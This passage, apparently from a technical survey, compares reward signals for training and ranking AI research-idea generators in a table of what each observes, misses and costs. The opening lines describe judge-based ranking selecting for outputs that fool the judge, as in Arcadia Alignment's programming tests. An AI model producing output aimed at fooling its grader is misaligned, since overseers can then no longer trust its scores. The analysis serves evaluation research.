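When a judge only filters outputs, a bad verdict doesn't affect what the generator writes next. Ranking can still select for whatever fools the judge, as happened in Arcadia Alignment's programming tests when a judge alone made the selection.

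Ranking also takes extra computation every time someone uses the system. A developer can combine ranking with training, for example by training on rubrics and then using debate to choose among the finished plans.

### What each reward can and can't see

The table includes the deliberating panel for comparison.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Cost per output | Evidence on research ideas |
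|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberating panel | Whether the method matches a published one | Good ideas that differ from the paper; most practical problems | Five calls to a large model | Experts rated the ideas as more novel, but the trained model chose from ten attempts |
| Rubric taken from a paper | How many of ten requirements the plan meets | Whether the plan works; needless complexity, if the grader is weak | Grading by a copy of the starting model | Experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons |
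| Rubrics tuned on expert texts | Features that separate expert from generated writing | Whether the research is sound or new | Grading by a very large judge, plus the work of revising the rubrics | None, since the tests cover writing only |
| Discriminator combined with a check | Resemblance to human work, among outputs that pass | Good features that are rare in human work | The check and one reading by the discriminator, which also needs training | None |
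| Keywords from a reference | Shared terms, their order, and formatting | The same idea in different words | Almost nothing once the keywords exist | None |
| Predicted preference | What reviewers or one researcher would probably like | Whether the idea works | Scoring by a reward model; *TIGER* adds a rewrite | Developers have applied it to research ideas, but approval doesn't show that an idea works |
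| Experiment | A measured result | Importance; good ideas that the coding model can't implement | One GPU, or eight GPUs for 25 minutes, in Si and colleagues' tasks | The average idea improved, but the best didn't |
| Debate used for ranking | Which existing hypothesis wins the argument | Faults that the judge can't recognise | Several model calls for each comparison, every time someone uses it | Says nothing about training, because the generator doesn't learn from the ranking |
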